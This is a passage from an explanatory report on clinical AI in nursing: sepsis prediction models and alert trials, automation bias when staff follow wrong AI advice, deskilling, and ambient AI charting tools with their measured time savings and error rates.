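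The Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis at a threshold that Epic recommended, yet it issued alerts on 18% of all patients, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Out of 1,000 patients, about 180 would trigger an alert, and roughly 23 of them would have sepsis. Another 47 would have sepsis but no alert.

Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of when sepsis begins. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US public health authorities use, and excluded scores from after treatment began. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. A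 doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could therefore raise the score, which would then count as a correct prediction.

Epic replied that the model is meant to identify patients whose sepsis is hard to recognise, and that hospitals have to tune it before use. A useful warning would identify such patients, but those the model caught and clinicians had missed made up only 7% of patients with sepsis. Tuning matters, and a hospital that wants fewer alerts can choose a stricter threshold. But the AUC already covers every possible threshold, so changing the threshold alone cannot fix a model that ranks patients badly.

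Later work in Michigan, covering 77,000 adult inpatients, confirmed the problem with timing. The model looked accurate when researchers included scores from after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, by which time clinicians already suspected it (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors*, 2024). Results also varied widely between hospitals, with outside tests of the first version producing AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

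### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. Each hospital can train it on its own past patients, and it uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems while the old model ran silently.

The new version was better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, a test the old model had failed. Among patients it correctly flagged, the typical warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that sign, depending on the site.

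Nurses would still see mostly false alerts. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score updates every 15 minutes, and only one in 21 to 35 scores above the threshold came within 12 hours of the start of sepsis. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number but did not make them more accurate. The threshold ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across sites, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

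The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and at the University of Michigan 30% of sepsis cases began in that period. Wong and colleagues left those patients out of their accuracy figures. They also collected their data while staff could see the new alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics used to define sepsis. The sepsis rate did not change after the switch, so this effect is probably small.

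The study did not measure whether patients lived longer. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Trials of sepsis alerts

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies that compare deaths with and without a sepsis alert. It finds a 19% lower risk of death with an alert (confidence interval 9% to 29%) and no clear change in admissions to intensive care. I would discount this figure somewhat, because hospitals tend to bring in an alert as part of a wider effort on sepsis, which may itself prevent deaths. An alert can also lead doctors to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among "sepsis patients" even if the same number of people die.

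Random assignment deals with both problems as long as researchers count everyone on the ward, not only those with a diagnosis. The largest such trial, by Arabi and colleagues in *JAMA*, ran on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. In its stepped-wedge design, every ward starts without the alert, and groups of wards switch over in random order until all have it. This suits hospitals that don't want to deny anyone the tool permanently. It also lets researchers separate the effect of the alert from changes over time, which mattered here because the pandemic began about five months in.

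The alert was far simpler than CONCERN or Epic's model. It used a point score called qSOFA, which gives one point each for 22 or more breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or below, and reduced alertness. Two points triggered the alert. The night nurse's patient with 28 breaths a minute and a blood pressure of 110/68 would score one, so the alert would not go off.

Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert (confidence interval 7% to 23%). In the 12 hours after an alert, patients were about twice as likely to get intravenous fluids as similar patients whose alert had stayed hidden, and 30% more likely to have a blood test for lactate, which rises in severe sepsis. Fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure. But more patients needed dialysis or a similar treatment for failing kidneys, more caught *Clostridioides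 difficile* (a gut infection that antibiotics make more likely), and staff made more emergency resuscitation calls. The alert may have kept some patients alive long enough to need dialysis. The extra gut infections seem more likely to be a harm of treating more people for sepsis.

Smaller trials have had mixed results on whether alerts speed up antibiotics. At Stanford, Downing and colleagues (2019) randomly showed or hid a sepsis alert for 1,123 ward patients, and a little over a third of patients in both groups got new antibiotics within three hours. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to usual care or to a flag in the record plus a message to the department's pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and message and 3.0 hours with usual care. The flag came from the first version of Epic's model,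 the one that had performed so poorly in Michigan. The trial was too small to show an effect on deaths.

### What the successful systems had in common

Accuracy does not distinguish the systems that helped from those that didn't. The Saudi alert used three observations that any nurse could add up, and the Cleveland alert used a model with a poor record of accuracy.

The studies differ more clearly in whether care changed after the warning. Saudi patients got more fluids and tests, Cleveland patients got antibiotics sooner, and patients on CONCERN units went to intensive care more often. At Stanford, treatment stayed the same, and an alert is unlikely to affect deaths if it doesn't change treatment.

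One way to make warnings change care is to give someone the job of responding to them. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, did this with its Advance Alert Monitor. Specially trained nurses working remotely checked each warning and called the hospital's rapid response nurse only if it seemed real, so ward nurses did not see the warnings they screened out. The Cleveland pharmacists had a similar role on a smaller scale. Patients who reached Kaiser's warning threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals that did not have the system yet. Kaiser introduced the system one hospital at a time without randomising, so other improvements could account for part of the difference.

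CONCERN doesn't fit this explanation well. Its hospitals kept their existing rules on when to call for help, and nobody was assigned to respond to a red marker. Perhaps it was enough that the doctor could see the same colour as the nurse who was phoning, which the doctors at Mayo could not. Or perhaps the training and attention that came with the project helped. No trial has compared the same score with and without a dedicated responder, so we can't say how much the score and the responder each contribute.

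As with alarms, a single hospital will rarely see enough deaths to tell whether early warnings save lives. Even an effect as large as CONCERN's, a fall in the death rate from 0.95% to 0.55%, would take more than 7,000 patients in each group to detect reliably, and one the size of the Saudi result would take several times as many. But a hospital can find out within weeks how often a doctor comes after a warning and how long the patient then waits for treatment.

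## When the AI is wrong, do nurses notice?

Early warnings seem to help patients when staff change their care in response. But staff who act on correct warnings will sometimes act on wrong ones too, and in experiments nurses often did not notice the AI's errors.

Automation bias can lead a nurse into errors of commission and errors of omission. If software wrongly reports from a photograph that the skin around a wound is waterlogged, a nurse who then switches to a more absorbent dressing makes an error of commission. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) gives an invented example of an error of omission. A night nurse on an understaffed surgical ward uses a dashboard to decide which alarms matter. It rates one patient as low risk, so she moves on, and minutes later his oxygen level plunges. The software had missed a slow rise in his heart rate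 over several hours. Omissions are hard to investigate afterwards because the chart doesn't record a nurse's decision not to look.

### Why people follow a wrong answer

One explanation is that people check less. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, they are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it is usually reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. All three conditions may apply to a nurse finishing a night shift.

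A more accurate tool can leave fewer errors uncaught even if nurses check it less. Suppose one tool is wrong in 10% of cases and nurses catch half of its errors, while a better tool is wrong in 2% of cases and nurses catch none. Fewer errors go uncaught with the better tool (2% of cases against 5%), but the hospital is then relying on a check that nurses no longer provide.

Another explanation is anchoring, where people start from the machine's answer and adjust it too little. A nurse who would have rated her concern about a patient at 7 out of 10 might settle on 5 after seeing a low risk score, even though she has read every result. Time pressure could also matter, since accepting an answer is quicker than working one out. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and short deadlines among the conditions that make automation bias more likely.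 More staff would help rushed nurses but probably wouldn't prevent anchoring.

### The Ohio State experiment

In the main experiment on nursing, engineers at Ohio State University recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*). Each participant reviewed past intensive care records of ten real patients, as if monitoring them remotely, and rated from 0 to 10 their concern that each patient would need emergency care. Accurate participants gave high ratings to the patients who had emergencies and low ratings to the others.

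Participants always saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what else was on the screen:

- no AI help
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care
- AI annotations marking the data most relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by over 100%. In their article for AI Frontiers, the researchers put the improvement at 53% to 67% and the decline at 96% to 120%.

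A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers measured the change in nurses' concern relative to how well they could tell emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaided nurses rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 3 for non-emergencies, a gap of four points. If a misleading prediction lowers their concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 3, that is a 100% loss, and they are no more concerned about that patient than about a non-emergency patient. At 120%, they are slightly less concerned about the emergency patient. A 50% gain would raise the rating from 7 to 9.

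The AI did the most damage on cases that nurses handled easily on their own. When it showed a misleading prediction for some of these cases, nurses consistently misjudged them. AI Frontiers adds that the nurses did not reliably recognise which predictions were right. The researchers do not think the nurses were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the software. That view fits anchoring on the prediction better than reduced checking.

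### Why the explanations hardly mattered

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even though a nurse could compare the highlighted data with the prediction and see when they disagreed. Annotations on their own had a similar but weaker effect to the prediction, helping when the AI was right and hurting when it was wrong.

The screen's design is one likely reason. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that it "swept everything else away". Nurses can take in a bar at a glance, but to use annotations they have to read the chart and reason about it, which they could already do without AI.

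Explanations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that software usually calculates an explanation after the prediction, as an approximation of how the model reached it. Different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same prediction.

### How much the experiment can tell a hospital

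Only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses, far too few to show how experienced nurses respond. The students had varying amounts of clinical training. The analysis accounted for this, but a student may still accept a red bar that a nurse with ten years on the ward would question.

The nurses also worked from a screen, so the result applies most directly to virtual nurses and other remote monitoring. At a bedside they might have noticed grey skin or confusion, as the nurses whose worry predicted deterioration often do. No patient was in danger, and participants rated their concern rather than deciding whether to call a doctor.

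The researchers chose the ten cases to include strong, mediocre and poor predictions, so the experiment measures what happens when the AI is wrong, but not how often that would happen on a ward. If every prediction were as good as the best in the study or as bad as the worst, the gains would outweigh the losses as long as fewer than about one in three were misleading. Morey and colleagues object to such averages because many small improvements can hide one missed emergency. A hospital needs to know both the average effect and what happens to patients when the tool's predictions are wrong.

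### Nurses and wounds

In an experiment for *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues asked qualified staff in Germany, 133 nurses and 77 physicians, to judge from photographs whether the skin at the edge of a chronic wound was macerated (softened by prolonged contact with fluid). The participants judged six images without AI and then six with AI recommendations, three of which were wrong. The researchers had not told them that the advice could be wrong.

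Nurses agreed with the wrong recommendations 39% of the time and physicians 38%, with "not sure" counting as half an agreement. Staff with certified wound care training agreed 29% of the time, compared with 46% for those without it. The researchers removed workload and time pressure from the task, so automation bias can occur without them, though both may make it worse.

Some of these people would have been wrong without any advice. The best available baseline comes from the same group's *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (Kücking, Hübner and Busch, 2025), in which 481 health professionals judged 30 wound images unaided. Those with a wound care qualification were wrong on 15% of the images and those without on 27%. Wrong advice therefore seems to have nearly doubled the error rate in both groups. The comparison is rough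 because the two studies used different images, and the unaided study included only images on which all five wound experts had agreed.

A later paper, *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), covers 223 physicians and nurses doing the same task. Their odds of a right answer were ten times higher when the AI's recommendation was correct. For example, if staff were right 61% of the time with wrong advice, they would be right about 94% of the time with correct advice. Overall, staff were not clearly more or less accurate with AI than in the unaided round.

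In the earlier paper, nurses agreed with wrong advice about nine percentage points more often than physicians after adjustment for training and other factors, but in the later paper profession had no significant effect. The training result is more useful to a hospital, which can send nurses on a wound care course.

### Does experience protect people?

Experienced radiologists are still misled, though less easily than beginners. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and sorted them into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

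| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested the tool only on those cases would find that experience made little difference. Even the most experienced readers were more than a third less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. However, the suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, much more often than in real screening systems, and the readers' answers did not affect any woman's treatment.

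Sánchez also describes a test of omission errors, in which ten British breast-screening readers each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. A mark in the wrong place gives the reader something to examine, but an unmarked image looks the same whether the AI is right or wrong, as does a green marker to a ward nurse.

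People can be just as quick to believe bad advice from a human. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether they believed the same incorrect advice came from an AI system or a human expert. A junior nurse who accepts a senior colleague's mistaken reassurance makes much the same error. But a software mistake can affect more patients than one colleague's mistake, because the software can repeat it on every ward.

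### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct advice from AI, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* traces the idea to experiments in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when its forecasts were better than a person's. This aversion is related to the distrust that false alarms cause. Over-trust and aversion can exist on one ward, as in Timișoara, where Clej and colleagues labelled some nurses over-trusting and others resistant.

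In a Swedish study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care physicians and medical students, who had to choose between a normal ear and two kinds of middle-ear disease. The participants then saw the same photographs with invented AI advice, which was wrong for three of the images. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but on the three images with wrong advice it fell from 41% to 25%.

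| First answer | AI advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,848 | 284 |
| Right | Wrong | 148 | 174 |
| Wrong | Right | 784 | 746 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 411 |

When the advice contradicted a right answer, participants gave up that answer in 174 of 322 cases (54%). When the advice would have corrected a wrong answer, they still answered wrongly in 746 of 1,530 cases (49%). Missed corrections were about four times as common as right answers given up because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. The 746 answers would have been wrong without the AI too, whereas the AI probably caused most of the 174 errors. Some changes were just inconsistency, since participants also gave up a right answer 9% of the time when the AI agreed with it.

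Other experiments point the same way:

- In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for early cancer in the gullet disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners seemed particularly reluctant to trust the AI.
- Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, found that people judging X-rays for fractures took longer over advice they believed came from an algorithm, even when the alternative was advice from expert radiologists.
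- Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The researchers thought that physicians might have dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test this.

### How far should a nurse follow the machine?

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, puts both errors into one formula. If *R* is the share of cases in which the nurse follows the AI, *A* is the AI's accuracy and *p* is her own accuracy, then

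error rate = *R* × (1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*) × (1 − *p*)

A nurse's total errors are the wrong AI advice she follows plus the mistakes she makes by herself. In the German studies of wounds, the AI was right about 90% of the time and unaided staff 79%. At those rates, a nurse would be wrong 10% of the time if she always followed the AI, 21% if she never did, and 15.5% if she followed it in half of cases, chosen without regard to whether it was right.

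By this arithmetic, a nurse should follow any tool that is more accurate than she is, but she would do much better if she overruled it only when it was wrong. If her mistakes and the tool's were unrelated, both would be wrong in only about 2% of cases. The experiments suggest that people achieve little of this possible gain because they can't tell which advice to reject.

Tajima also estimates that a tool needs about 89% accuracy to keep errors below 10% when a novice nurse does a complex task. This estimate uses a simpler version of the formula, which assumes that the nurse is always right when she ignores the AI. It is based on data from lay people, recruited online, who used software to predict the outcome of speed dates, and Tajima based the effects of experience and complexity on theory. Hospitals should not use the estimate as a standard, and Tajima calls for experiments on nurses.

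### Judging first, showing doubt and training

One proposed remedy is for nurses to form their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. This gives them something to compare with the advice and should weaken anchoring. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read X-rays before receiving AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by only 4.8 points when it was wrong, though students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong.

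The most encouraging result comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a simulated intensive care ward in London, 38 physicians examined a mannequin with sepsis and set doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug before seeing an AI recommendation. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion.

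The physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, though some of those refusals may have been reasonable because nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient. The unsafe doses were extreme, which made them easier to spot than a slightly wrong risk score, and the researchers had warned the physicians that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of the physicians, showed that those physicians looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than safe ones. They did not look more at the AI's explanations, or go back to the monitor and chart to find out what was wrong.

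Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice does not reliably protect against wrong advice. Hedman's participants all answered unaided first and still gave up correct answers. None of these studies compared people who judged first with people who saw the advice first, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Judging first would also be awkward on a ward where a coloured marker appears beside the patient's name, because the nurse sees the colour before reaching the bed.

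The Ohio State screens gave a percentage and Hedman's gave a probability for each diagnosis, but these numbers describe the patient, not the reliability of the model. A 5% risk could mean that the patient is safe, or that the model lacks the blood test that would show he isn't. Rayo's team wants software to show people where its picture differs from reality, even when the software cannot detect the difference. Displaying the age of each reading might help, because a nurse could see that the score predates the patient's fever. None of the experiments here compared displays with and without the model's own uncertainty.

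Warnings about AI error have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments on a made-up diagnostic task and concludes that a warning makes people less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers told them that the system was unreliable. A general warning doesn't help nurses identify the cases in which the AI is wrong, and it may make them reject more good advice.

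The evidence on training favours clinical skill over lessons about AI, though not conclusively. Staff with wound care training were less easily misled, but the training wasn't randomly assigned, and people who choose it may be more careful anyway. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, yet those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced this effect. Practice on cases with planted errors would train staff more directly to notice when the AI is wrong.

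### Do nurses lose the skill?

If clinical skill protects nurses from wrong advice, a tool that weakens that skill leaves them less protected. The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They counted only procedures done without the AI, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after.

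The share of these unaided procedures in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The AI may still have helped patients overall, since in a separate randomised trial it raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% while doctors were using it.

The Polish study was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The doctors may also have kept their ability but paid less attention because they had become used to the prompts. If so, a few weeks without the AI might restore their old habits.

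No comparable measurement seems to exist for nurses. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that researchers raised deskilling only occasionally and had not systematically tested it over time. Marc Benoy of Summa Health told Becker's Hospital Review that AI adopted without proper training "can quietly reshape how nurses think, act and care". His worry is informed, but he gave no data.

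Students and new nurses risk never acquiring the skill in the first place. A researcher who studies programmers told Scientific American that people can perform well by relying on the AI's skills without developing their own. A new nurse whose screen always ranks her patients by risk may get little practice at ranking them herself.

The effect would be measurable. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines a "skilling effect" as the difference in results between people who used a tool and then lost it and people who never had it. It proposes trials that randomise when each person gains and loses the tool. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance it reviewed dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

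On a ward, such a trial could use the 0-to-4 worry rating from the Mayo Clinic study. Some nurses would work with a deterioration score for six months and then lose it, others would never have it, and reviewers would check which group's ratings better matched patients' outcomes. The answer would be useful to hospitals because nurses have to recognise deteriorating patients without the software during an outage.

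## What happens when AI drafts the nurse's chart?

A nurse who checks an AI-drafted chart has usually just examined the patient, unlike most people in those experiments. But she has far more to check, because ambient documentation is meant to draft many of the hundreds of flowsheet entries she makes in a shift.

### From speech to flowsheet

Microsoft's *Overview of the Dragon Copilot experience for nurses* describes how a nurse uses the company's own product, which works inside Epic's phone app. The nurse finds the patient in the app, gets the patient's consent, starts recording and speaks her observations as she does the assessment. In the corridor she can add anything she forgot or did not want to say in front of the patient. She then reviews the drafted entries on her phone or a computer, edits them and files them in the chart.

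Software first turns the recording into text using speech recognition, then drafts the chart from that text. Tools that write doctors' notes from speech have made significantly more errors for Black patients, according to *Nurse.org*'s *AI Charting Tools Show Racial Bias and Make Errors*.

A language model then has to put the text into the right rows. Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models*, describe how a team at Microsoft did this. One hospital's flowsheets can have thousands of rows, too many for most models to take in at once, so the system works in three stages:

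1. It splits the transcript into segments, each about one clinical matter.
2. For each segment, it searches the hospital's list for the rows closest in meaning.
3. The model reads the segment alongside only those rows and fills in the values, choosing from the permitted options where a row has a fixed list.

If the nurse says the dressing is dry and the pain is about a four, the first stage separates the wound statement from the pain statement, the second finds the pain-score rows, and the third enters 4. A mistake in the second stage is hard to recover from because the correct row never reaches the model.

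The team tested the system on 149 short dictations by nurses at three hospitals, containing 1,788 observations. The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged an F1 score of 92.4 out of 100. F1 combines the share of the tool's entries that are right with the share of the nurse's observations that it captures. If those two shares were equal, about one entry in 13 would be wrong and one observation in 13 missing, so an average dictation of 12 observations would have nearly one error of each kind. Newer models probably do better, but dictation is easier to follow than a nurse chatting with a patient while relatives talk.

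The models struggled most with choosing a value on a medical scale for a described situation and with inferring an identifier the nurse hadn't stated. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based Nurse Observation Extraction* (2026), a system captured 69% of observations when given only worked examples and 85% when also given definitions of the chart's rows. Even with the definitions, 19% of its entries were wrong. A hospital with vaguely named or duplicated rows would probably get worse results.

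### Why nurses have to say it aloud

A doctor's consultation is mostly talk, and much of the note comes from the patient's story and the doctor's explanation. The note is prose, so the software has some freedom in its wording. Nurses do much of their assessment in silence, feeling a pulse or looking at a heel, and they have to enter a specific value in a specific cell of the flowsheet.

Cheryl Denison, who works on clinical software at the St Louis health system Mercy, told Wicklund (2025), in *Ambient AI for Nurses*, that nurses tend to keep their assessments in their heads. They have to say them aloud for the tool to work. In her example, a nurse says "Pulses are palpable" and the AI records every pulse as palpable, because she has not said which ones she felt. If she had felt only the pulses in the feet, the chart would contain normal findings that nobody had checked. A nurse who later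 found no pulse behind one knee would think it had been there that morning.

Denison advises nurses to say "pedal pulses" if they mean the feet, but this works only when the nurse remembers to do it. A safer design would leave the unspecified rows empty or prompt her to specify which pulses she meant.

Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, told Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, that nursing schools will have to teach students to "speak everything". He also said that on a children's ward the software has to distinguish the patient from the family. If a mother mentions her own headache, it must not end up in her child's chart.

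Speaking aloud also changes the visit. Denison says that patients like it because they feel nurses are talking to them more. But a nurse may not want to tell a frightened patient that his wound looks worse. Recording in the corridor only partly solves this, because by then she is working from memory. Koeszegi (2026), in *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers*, describes 40 recordings of real care in Austrian nursing homes. These revealed privacy and autonomy requirements that the earlier design work had not. Every summary contained something useful for the chart, but the summaries also included inaccurate or irrelevant content.

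Some tools don't record the whole visit. In *What 2 Million Flowsheet Rows Tell Us About Ambient Documentation for Nurses*, written for the vendor Aiva Health, Visker (2026) gives the example of a nurse who names the room and then reports a pain score, a warm compress, half a lunch eaten and 150 cc of urine in one spoken entry. This is closer to dictation. The software has less to misinterpret because the nurse chooses what goes in, but the nurse has to stop to make the entry.

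### The German study

*Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, by Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues, provides the most detailed measurement of nurses' time, from long-term care in Germany. Observers followed 52 registered nurses from 14 facilities through a full morning shift, and followed 44 of them again about eight weeks after their facility introduced the voize app. The observations totaled about 770 hours. Nurses dictate to voize on a phone, and it sorts what they say into structured entries for them to approve. It does not listen to the whole conversation with the resident.

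| Task | Minutes per shift before | Minutes per shift after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or dictating entries | 44.2 | 31.0 |
| Taking notes | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Looking up information | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Reviewing entries | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Logging in, waiting, walking to the computer | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 53.9 | 39.1 |

After adjustment, nurses spent 15 fewer minutes on documentation (95% confidence interval 8 to 22), a drop of 28%. The middle half of the nurses saved between 3 and 22 minutes, and some took longer than before.

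The study had no control group, so a change in the residents or the workload could account for part of the difference. The facilities reported no other major changes, but the researchers did not record how many residents each nurse had. One of the five authors works for the company that makes voize, and the other four are at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The bigger concern is that all the observers were also employees of the company, hired for the study, and they could see whether a nurse was using the app.

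The nurses thought they had saved 31 minutes, about twice what the observers measured, which is a good reason to be wary of pilots that rely on staff estimates.

Their ratings of the documentation's completeness fell from 3.27 to 2.83 out of 5, and of its quality from 3.38 to 3.03. Neither drop was statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. But nobody audited the entries, so nurses may have saved some of the time by recording less.

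The result may not carry over to hospitals either. These nurses spent about 11% of an eight-hour shift on documentation, compared with roughly a third in the American hospital logs. AI drafting could therefore save hospital nurses more time, but the software would also have more rows to fill in and could make more errors.

### The Wisconsin trial

A randomised trial at a hospital in Madison, Wisconsin, should give a firmer answer on whether ambient AI saves nursing staff time. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Ambient AI for Reducing Nursing Staff Documentation Time*, the researchers plan to enrol 250 nurses and nursing assistants. They use a stepped-wedge design, like that of the Saudi sepsis trial, and randomly assign whole units to three groups that start using the software in weeks 8, 11 and 14. The stated aims are to reduce time spent in flowsheets and improve staff wellbeing.

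The trial began in May 2026 and was due to finish in December, according to Tundra Space's *Ambient AI for Reducing Nursing Staff Documentation Time*. The team has not yet reported results.

Random assignment will fix much of what is wrong with the German study, but the trial can directly compare users with non-users for only six weeks, because nobody has the software before week 8 and everybody has it from week 14. During those weeks the users will still be learning to narrate their work. The stated aims also don't include accuracy, so the trial could find a large time saving without showing whether the charts got better or worse.

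An earlier randomised trial in the same health system found that ambient AI saved doctors and other practitioners 30 minutes a day and reduced burnout, according to the UW School of Medicine and Public Health. That result explains some of the enthusiasm for ambient AI, but those clinicians were writing notes, which suit it better than flowsheets do.

### Figures from vendors and pilots

Hospitals and vendors report similar time savings but give less information about how they measured them. HealthExec's *Ambient AI can win big for nursing* reports that Bon Secours Mercy Health, based in Cincinnati, found that ambient documentation saved 20.6 minutes per nurse in a 12-hour shift. The paper's lead author has since become chief nursing officer at Microsoft. The paper also extrapolates that the whole system might save 36.3 minutes if its other units matched the leading ones. The leading units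 may have had simpler patients or keener staff, so 20.6 minutes is the better guide.

Bon Secours told nurses to use the tool with every patient. That requirement avoids a bias in most pilots, where the volunteers are people who expect to like the software.

Mercy in St Louis, a separate organisation, says about two-thirds of the nurses it surveyed found that ambient AI helped them and reduced stress and burnout. It has also tested Art, an Epic assistant that drafts end-of-shift notes from the chart, organised around the patient's goals in the care plan. At Mercy, the average time per note fell from 3.5 minutes to 32 seconds, according to *Epic's New AI Assistant Is Changing End-of-Shift Charting for Nurses*. Across all the hospitals using Art, the average saving was only about a minute a note. Epic also says that nurses at Riverside Health who use its summaries spend 10% to 20% less time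 reviewing notes than colleagues who don't (Epic's *Nurses save time and keep families connected using AI*). Some of that difference could arise because nurses who choose a new tool may already have been quicker readers.

### Summaries and handoffs

Nurses also receive AI summaries of care they did not see. At Children's Health in Dallas, surgeons use an AI tool to turn their notes into a summary for the intensive care nurses who care for the child after an operation. A team of nurses there evaluated 117 summaries, comparing the AI's with the surgeons' on nine qualities. The AI's summaries did better on seven, according to *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, November 2026). They spelled out abbreviations, and the nurses found them clearer and more thorough.

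Its summaries were not always accurate or up to date, though, and those qualities matter most when a child arrives from surgery. Lindsey Patto, who presented the results, said that some passages make a nurse wonder whether the surgeon really meant that. The nurses were rating documents, so the results do not show whether children did any better. A wrong statement may even be more convincing in clear prose than in a terse note full of abbreviations.

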